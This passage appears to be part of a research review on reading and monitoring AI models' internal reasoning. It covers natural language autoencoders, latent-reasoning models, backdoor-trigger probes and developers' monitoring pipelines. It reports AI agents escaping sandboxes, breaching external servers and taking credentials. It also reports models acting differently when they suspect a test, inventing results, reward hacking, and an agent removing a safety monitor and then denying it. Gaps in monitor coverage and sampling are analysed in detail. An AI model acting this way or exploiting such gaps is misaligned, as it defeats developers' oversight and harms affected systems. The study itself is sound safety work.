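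Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on an openly available NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test checked whether the NLA's own description or an alternative gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against fluent alternatives that changed one claim to something false, it did so in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 percentage points), where chance would be 50%.

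Changing one token turned the reconstructed vector by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. The change was also almost at right angles to the existing error, so it barely changed that distance. The false descriptions also worked about as well as the originals for identifying which conversation an activation came from (94.9% versus 95.0%).

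The experiment covers one small model, and the result for single false claims comes from only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original description was true, though NLAs often make false statements. Anyone could check the tested claims against the conversation, but claims about the model's motives are harder to check, and a good reconstruction gives little reason to trust them.

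Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some ways to tell which claims are more reliable. False claims usually had the general subject right and the detail wrong. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the text named a particular chronicle. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training on the same objective is unlikely to solve the problem.

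One possible remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another model check each description against the text. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague, since a vague description contains fewer claims that can be wrong. The checker also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not verify them. An NLA trained this way may therefore describe the text more accurately without becoming more accurate about the model's motives.

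Researchers can test some claims about the model's inner state by changing its activations. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

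This is good evidence that something the NLA described was affecting the choice. But Šekrst and Geld argue that it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about what earns a reward. The result was also fragile. The model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

### Tests for unspoken knowledge

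A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. To look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not write down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of its responses and ran the NLA on them. A grader marked the whole transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA found signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote this suspicion down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with users. The comparison with ordinary use is important because one flagged token is enough to flag a whole transcript. If the grader were wrong about 0.1% of tokens,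 with independent errors, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. In another comparison, it flagged two of 50 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, and both were about designing evaluations.

The researchers also rewrote the tests to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. Measured awareness rose when they pushed the activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, so the NLA may not have detected a belief about being tested. The method can also miss awareness that the model writes about. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the text showed, probably because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

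Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal fabrications by Qwen3-8B. They wrote 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model reliably invented a result and did not admit it. Some of the NLA's descriptions revealed the fabrication with phrases such as "mock license records". The false positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. But success varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare NLA designs.

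They also gave Qwen essays and asked it to guess each writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it could not easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the essays, so a stronger monitor might find some of the same information from text alone.

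NLAs were less useful for working out why a model gave a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen misleading hints and tested whether the NLA could distinguish mistakes caused by a hint from mistakes the model would have made anyway. Its score on this test did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They cite another 2026 study in which NLAs did no better than the transcript at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done, which would seriously limit their use for detecting hidden influences, such as the effect of a patient's sex on a diagnosis.

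Longer training can make an NLA less useful. Its ability to reveal when a book was written, or the method behind an unwritten calculation, improved early in training and then declined, even as its reconstructions kept getting better. The verbalizer has limited space, so it may replace information an auditor needs with details that help more in rebuilding the vector.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of the same model with little loss, so developers may not need to train a new one after every update. Developers may also save computation by describing the average activation over a longer passage. Bazzani and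 Mossing found that averaging helped with fabrications, which affected many neighbouring tokens, but hid secret words, which were mostly detectable at a single position.

### Reading the monitor's activations

Developers could apply an NLA to the monitor instead of the agent. A weak monitor's activations might contain evidence of reward hacking even when it answers that the agent did nothing wrong. In July 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs could recover this evidence from Qwen and Gemma models that were judging coding agents' work. They trained a simple classifier to detect reward hacking from the words in NLA descriptions taken at eight evenly spaced points in each transcript.

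The classifier did better than the monitor's own verdict on only one of three datasets. Most descriptions covered the text the monitor was reading at that point, such as the output of a command. On one task, the descriptions were almost identical for an agent that cheated and one that did not.

The NLA's descriptions were more useful when the researchers took them as the monitor answered whether the agent had reward hacked. These descriptions did better than the monitor's verdict on two of the datasets and about as well on the third. But the monitor's chain of thought recovered more of the missed hacks than the NLA did, and a probe on the monitor's activations was best overall. The NLA caught some hacks that the classifier missed when reading the chain of thought, so using both the NLA and the chain of thought might help.

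The monitor had only read the transcripts, so the result does not show how useful an NLA would be on the agent itself. The classifier also had to be trained on labelled examples of reward hacking. A very small language model that read the same descriptions without such training did little better than chance, although larger models did better.

### An audit for an implanted goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs could help find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training included made-up documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, which score responses during training. The fictional study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of these preferences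 and conceal why.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and wrote a report on the root cause of the target's behaviour. In different runs, the researchers also gave it an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. They trained the NLA and SAE on general text that did not include the made-up documents. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each report, which succeeded only if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, and not if it merely found odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

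According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found a reference to known biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the made-up documents and failed with one that wasn't trained on them.

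Searching the training data could work better than either tool. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The NLA gave them no added benefit and may have distracted them. It helped when they could search all the data, because they tended to look mainly at the later stages of training and miss the study. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

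The comparison supports using NLAs, but the audit was easier than a real one. Earlier research had shown which layer contained a feature for biases in reward models, and the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The auditors also knew that the target was misaligned, so the results don't show how often they would accuse a harmless model. The researchers adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, although they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. Even with these advantages, auditors with an NLA but no training data failed more than 80% of the time.

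### What a model is ready to put into words

NLAs and oracles both depend on a language model being able to put an activation into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on which representations a model can put into words. They call a representation verbalizable if the model is ready to talk about it when the occasion arises, even if it never does. For example, a representation of "trick" might be active while a model writes ordinary code. If the conversation later turned to what the model was doing, that representation would make it more likely to use the word.

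They find these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model writes, now or later in the text. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts removes effects that occur only in a particular context. For each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

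The matrix J_ℓ converts an activation at layer ℓ into its average effect on the final layer. The matrix W, which the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token, is then applied to the result. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for the activation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for everything that combinations of a few of these word directions can represent.

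Researchers suppressed the J-space to test whether its representations affect behaviour. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. In some safety tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations behind those words could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

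In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruption. Removing the representations this training had added undid most of the improvement. These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of words because they show that the representations influence the model's behavior.

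The lens also gave suggestive results on two deliberately misaligned models. It found "reward" and "bias" in one trained to score well with reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. But a single word can be ambiguous, since "trick" could refer to the model's own plan or to a trick it suspects the user of playing.

Most of a model's features lie outside the J-space. They support more automatic processing, such as parsing a sentence, and a misaligned habit might work the same way. For example, a patient's sex might shift the model's reasoning about a diagnosis without becoming something the model can report. The lens also misses ideas that need more than one token unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

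NLAs may have a similar blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when methods that analyse its activations directly can detect it.

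## Tests on models that reason in vectors

Researchers developed most probes and translation tools on models that reason in text. Tests on models that reason in vectors have mostly used simpler methods, and nearly all the models were small and trained on narrow tasks such as school arithmetic. In the best cases, researchers could read the intermediate numbers in a calculation and change the answer by replacing one of them. Almost nobody has tested whether similar methods can detect misaligned reasoning.

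### Reading a calculation from six vectors

Much of this work uses Coconut, which feeds vectors back into the model in place of text, or a later method called CODI. A CODI model learns to answer questions both after writing out its reasoning and after producing a fixed number of vectors, usually six. Training also pushes the model's activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases, so the vectors have to do roughly the same job as the written reasoning.

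The simplest way to read one of these vectors is the logit lens, which treats the vector as though the model were about to write a word and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens is the Jacobian lens without the matrix J, so researchers don't have to estimate anything first.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied such tools to a CODI model with about 1 billion parameters. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The model has to say how many people are on the team.

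| Step | Calculation | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|
| New size of the team | 3 + 5 = 8 | Third vector |
| Additional recruits | 8 × 2 = 16 | Fifth vector |
| Total | 8 + 16 = 24 | Only in the answer |

Most of the other vectors did not decode to a clear word. Across 1,000 similar problems, the intermediate numbers were easy to read even when the model's answer was wrong, so being able to read a number doesn't establish that the model used it.

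To test that, the researchers replaced vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate number and fell if they had a different one. They also checked whether the answer changed as arithmetic predicts. For example, if the fifth vector represents 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often, perhaps because the prompt still contained the original numbers.

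When the researchers blurred those numbers by averaging over many versions of the prompt, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the normal prompt. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate numbers worked equally well. This is good evidence that the model was using the numbers in those two vectors.

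*CODI* (2025), which introduced the method, reported decoding valid intermediate results with over 75% accuracy on problems of up to three steps that the model answered correctly. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites another study in which CODI's vectors alternated between storing results and computing new ones. This alternation would fit the gap between the third and fifth vectors.

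### Longer calculations and unknown steps

The intermediate results can become unreadable when a problem takes more steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model to start with one number and repeat the same step for each number that follows: multiply by it, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves an intermediate result of 14, and the second gives the answer, 14 × 3 + 1 = 43.

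On problems of this length, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate result an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Giving the model up to 20 vectors did not reliably make the earlier ones readable.

The model may not have needed the intermediate results. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 gives the same remainder for 3, 8 and 13, so the model doesn't have to keep track of which of them it had. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no step loses information, and the model has to keep track of everything. With a prime divisor, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and its intermediate results were no longer readable at all. The model had largely failed to learn that version of the task, so this isn't evidence of capable reasoning that the tools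 missed. The longer problems with a divisor of 50 are more worrying for monitoring, because the model could learn to solve them even though only the end of its calculation was readable.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ran a broader test in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, training Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a Llama model (1 billion parameters). They gave the models arithmetic word problems and looked for every step of a known solution among the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of incorrect ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the higher rates were not simply due to chance.

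The search that produced these figures could take some numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without using a known solution. Their method takes the top number from each vector, lists sums that could have produced it, and tests each candidate by editing the question. If the 8 in the team problem came from 3 + 5, changing the 5 to a 6 should change the 8 to a 9. On the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a full set of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

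This is closer to what a monitor needs, but the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers, where an explanation would be most useful. It was also up to 49 points lower for the Llama version of Coconut than for the GPT-2 version, although the two CODI models differed little. The method also works only because the researchers already know that each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides.

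### Whether the model uses its vectors at all

A model can also produce vectors but make little use of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that shortening the sequence of vectors or removing it hardly ever changed the answer on two sets of logic puzzles. When they trained a single Coconut model to answer with or without the vectors, it did exactly as well without them. Coconut's success on these puzzles, which earlier work had credited to a parallel search in the vectors, seems to have come from training on worked solutions.

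*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models by swapping reasoning between questions. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, using reasoning it had produced either for the same question or for a different one.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before → after swap | Accuracy with Coconut vectors, before → after swap |
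|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Giving the models reasoning taken from a different question made their answers much worse when the reasoning was in words, but had almost no effect when it was in vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders. This is too strong as a general claim about latent reasoning, because the models had learned to use vectors on logic puzzles, while many MMLU questions mainly require recall.

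Whether vectors matter seems to depend on the task. Cywinski and colleagues found that, compared with answering directly, reasoning in vectors raised one CODI model's accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3% on one set of arithmetic problems but made no real difference on common-sense questions. How a model is trained also matters. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs of a model holding several possible answers in its vectors at once only in models trained from scratch to reason this way. Models adapted from ordinary ones used shortcuts instead.

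If a model ignores its reasoning vectors, a monitor's failure to find anything suspicious in them is very weak evidence against misalignment, because the computation that produces the answer happens elsewhere in the network.

### Reading looped models

Models that loop through the same layers have been harder to read. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on small sums such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the final answer, 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in prominence in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead.

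The researchers' results also depended on where in the model they looked and how they decoded the activations. At the end of a loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity", but the researchers got digits when they first passed the same activations through Huginn's final layers. A monitor that used only the logit lens at that point would have missed the arithmetic.

Huginn may have done little hidden reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it never scored above 4.93% without writing out its reasoning, even with 256 loops. With written reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under more lenient marking. The failure to find step-by-step reasoning in Huginn is therefore weak evidence about a model that reasons well in its loops.

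*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro. In six of the eight, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were settled after the first loop. Huginn settled more gradually, with 33% settled after the first loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Harder maths problems barely changed how the models behaved. However, these figures are averages over whole answers, and many tokens are easy to predict, so later loops could still matter for the few that are not.

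The developers of Ouro make a much more optimistic claim. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the model's successive loops as a "causally faithful reasoning trace", unlike written reasoning that a model might invent afterwards. If true, this would be very useful for monitoring, but a later study of the smaller Ouro model shows how hard it is to establish.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) made ten copies of each maths question that differed in a single digit. A probe that compared the copies could identify the digit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt with 92% to 97% accuracy. An ordinary probe, which uses one question at a time, was right only 15% to 23% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A probe can therefore fail to find information that is present in the activations.

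A probe can also seem to find a result that the model never computed. Every word or number that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including an irrelevant colour, so a probe that seems to find the sum of 3 and 5 might be detecting the two numbers separately in a model that never added them.

A probe may find a value that the model computed, but at a position where the model doesn't use it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, to name the capital of the country containing a given city. A probe could read the country at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing all the activations there with those from another question didn't change the model's answer. The model had already used the country at an earlier position.

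With stricter tests, Merin found a faint sign that Ouro computes an intermediate sum it doesn't write down. Replacing the corresponding part of its activations changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses the sum at that point.

### A test for misaligned reasoning

An intermediate number is unusually easy to look for because the researcher knows that it should exist and what it should be, it often fits in one token, and arithmetic predicts how changing it should change the answer. None of this holds for an unknown harmful intention. If the agent that altered the test had reasoned in vectors, the logit lens might show the same tokens, "7", "8" and "test", whether the agent was cheating or correcting a mistake.

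*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) presents the first attempt, and possibly still the only one, to detect misaligned reasoning in a model that reasons in vectors. Ramjee trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 on 10,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o, and tested it on another 1,000. Two artificial trigger tokens in the prompt controlled the model's behaviour. The arming trigger accompanied immoral reasoning, and the release trigger allowed that reasoning to lead to an immoral action.

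| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning used in training | Moral outputs in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

Prompts with only the arming trigger are the hard case for a monitor, because the model's output looks normal. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither. A probe on the first of six vectors was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with each later vector, reaching 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the early vectors.

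A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to detect the arming trigger itself, since it was present in every positive example in both training and testing. Merin's results make this quite likely, because even an irrelevant word left a trace in later activations. A fading trace of the trigger could also explain why accuracy fell from one vector to the next. The model could have behaved as it did just by detecting which triggers were in the prompt, without reasoning about harm. A better test would induce the same misaligned reasoning in several unrelated ways, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

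Even if the probe did detect immoral reasoning, an accuracy of 89.4% would be too low for routine monitoring. If its error rate were the same for both groups, it would wrongly flag about 1,050 of the 9,900 harmless coding sessions in the earlier example. Ramjee acknowledges that the results might not carry over to larger models, to agents that plan over many steps, or to misalignment that nobody planted. The experiment also didn't test whether changing the vectors would change the model's behaviour.

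### What investigators lose without a readable trace

Researchers monitor written reasoning, and they also use it as one of their main sources of labels for building other monitors. When Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models with hidden goals, they kept only the lies that the models had acknowledged in their reasoning. Without such admissions, a researcher who sees a false answer often can't tell whether the model was lying or mistaken. Some labels would remain without written reasoning, such as those that Hollinsworth and colleagues took from contradictions within a conversation, but these labels don't show why the model made a false statement.

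Readable reasoning also gives researchers something to check translations against. To make NLA descriptions more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing had another model compare them with the text that the target model was processing. If an agent produced 1,000 vectors between reading a bug report and editing a file, the checker could compare the translations only with the report and the edit. Training a translator to recover the prompt from the vectors would not solve this, because "fix the failing test" would be the correct output whether the agent was honest or cheating. A translator trained to write descriptions from which vectors can be accurately reconstructed could run on the agent's vectors, but Denamganaï found that a description with a false detail can reconstruct an activation almost as well as the original description.

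When a model's reasoning cannot be read, the chance of noticing a problem nobody was looking for may be the hardest thing to replace. OpenAI's researchers could read "Let's hack" in a transcript and find out which bug the agent was exploiting. A probe for lying would not have revealed the bug, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method would have searched only for sums. Investigators could still work backwards from a strange action, but they would have fewer clues about plans the model had not yet acted on.

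### The case for decodable latent reasoning

Some researchers are more optimistic. The post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that reading written reasoning will eventually fail anyway, and that vectors may be easier to interpret because each one holds a whole thought in one place. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) claims structural and causal evidence, from arithmetic and multi-step general reasoning questions, that the vectors are "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints".

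The team problem partly supports this view, since two vectors held most of the information that mattered. But Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, a small follow-up to Cywinski and colleagues' work, found that a decoder trained on ordinary text tokens decoded CODI's vectors better than one trained on the vectors themselves. When Liang and Pan removed both the written examples and the step that matches the two kinds of reasoning, the readable intermediate results disappeared. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with no written examples to imitate, might develop much stranger representations.

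Developers could therefore try to keep latent reasoning close to text. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model both to answer questions about images correctly and to produce written reasoning from its vectors. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), one part of the system reasons in vectors and a separate decoder turns each group of vectors into a piece of text. A monitor could read that text while the model still reasons in vectors.

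The weakness of a separate decoder is that its text never goes back into the reasoning. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, an ordinary model has to rely on its written steps, so they tend to include what it needs. With a separate decoder, the text could leave out the decision to cheat and the vectors would still lead to the same edit. Training can reward explanations that match examples of good reasoning, but this would also teach an agent that cheats to produce a good explanation. Developers would have to test the decoded text by changing the vectors and checking that the text and the behaviour change together.

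*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the text feeds back into the reasoning. At each step, a small added component determines whether the model produces a vector or a token, which becomes the input to the next step. A monitor could therefore read written steps that the model had also received as input. But the component learns which steps to write from examples chosen to help the model reason, rather than for monitoring. An agent might write down the number of failing tests, which it will need later, but leave its reason for changing one of those tests in the vectors.

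## What adding more monitors can and cannot make up for

Developers who can't read a model's reasoning can still run probes, check more of its traffic, compare its transcripts with outside records and alert a human sooner. Enhanced monitoring means adding or tightening such checks because a model is under suspicion or has become harder to read. It makes up for unreadable reasoning only if the extra checks catch cases that the existing ones would now miss.

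### OpenAI's four stages

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a system with many of these checks. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, the system spends little computation on most traffic and more on cases that look suspicious.

OpenAI first runs activation probes, which it tunes to flag as much misbehaviour as possible, even if that means many false alarms. Flagged traffic goes to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

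If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. One version looks for incidents that need a response, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and another looks for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive workloads, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

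These stages depend on readable reasoning to very different degrees:

| Stage | Evidence it uses | What it would lose without readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Activations | Nothing directly, but developers would have fewer good labels for training them |
| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought, tool calls | Most of its evidence of intent |
| Investigating agent | Full history, results of its own code | The agent's stated reasons, but not the sequence of events |
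| Comparison with outside records | Transcript, network logs, system records | Relatively little, but it receives only cases that earlier stages flagged |

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal traffic from its Codex coding agents, and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. But NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The first check on OpenAI's most advanced training and its everyday coding is therefore the one that unreadable reasoning would weaken most.

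Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) finds that all three companies rely on reading their models' reasoning and consider this fragile. Anthropic reviews transcripts after the event, using monitors weaker than the models they watch. For some of its traffic, it checks only a 0.2% sample, and the incidents in its cybersecurity tests occurred in that traffic.

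Random samples are useful for finding repeated misbehaviour but poor at catching a single serious act. If a kind of misbehaviour gets past OpenAI's probes n times, the chance that the 5% sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This reaches 51% after 14 cases and 95% after 59. With a 0.2% sample, it takes about 350 cases to have an even chance of including one. The reviewer still has to recognise the misbehaviour in the sample, and may fail to if the evidence was in the reasoning.

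### Evidence from two escapes

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 began during internal cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without misalignment monitors. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to stop the activity, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI had also expanded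 the system in response to this incident, so it already knew what the attack looked like.

The result is still useful, but much of the improvement came from having any monitors rather than none. Repeating the replay without the chain of thought would be more informative because it would show how much of the early warning depended on that reasoning.

A second escape, in September, is better evidence because the monitors had to catch it as it happened. A model in training used DNS queries, which normally look up website addresses, to reach the internet from an isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

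However, we can't tell from one success how many other escapes the monitors missed. Both cases also involved agents breaking out of a sandbox, which tends to leave traces in their commands and in network records. The two cases provide almost no evidence about sandbagging, which may leave no such traces.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, although OpenAI attributes part of the difference to having optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. OpenAI's description does not include detection rates.

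Monitoring can also fail because agents remove monitors or avoid them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October, three days after an agent switched off security alerts, as described earlier, another removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an outside review of the version of OpenAI's monitoring system in use until 21 July. The review found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

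*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the claim that monitors cover all internal use from the claim that they would detect misbehaviour if it occurred. A developer can improve coverage a lot without improving detection. Suppose monitors see 90% of the traffic and catch 90% of the misbehaviour in it. They catch 81% overall, and extending them to all of the traffic raises this to 90%. But if the reasoning then becomes unreadable and the monitors catch only 40% of the misbehaviour they see, the overall rate falls to 40% even with complete coverage.

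### Ten cases in a million

False alarms limit how quickly people can respond. At OpenAI, alerts from frontier training can reach someone at any hour, but alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours. OpenAI has turned off urgent alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

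False alarms can outnumber correct alerts, as in the earlier example with 10,000 coding sessions, and the problem gets worse as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a developer runs a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate on one million transcripts, ten of which contain serious misalignment. The monitor catches nine of the ten real cases but also raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of the other 999,990 transcripts), so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

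The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of transcripts that contain misalignment.

Now suppose the model stops writing down its plans and recall falls to 40%. The monitor catches four cases instead of nine, but still raises about 1,000 false alarms:

| Recall | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Total alerts |
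|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,004 |

The total number of alerts barely changes, so a reviewer would have no obvious sign that the monitor had become much worse. The developer could lower the threshold to catch more real cases, but this would also produce more false alarms. If restoring recall to 90% raised the false positive rate to 2%, there would be about 20,000 false alarms.

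Few developers could check that many by hand. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that human reviewers at Anthropic get through roughly 30 summaries a week. At that rate, even 1,000 alerts would take more than seven months. Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026) points to cybersecurity, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

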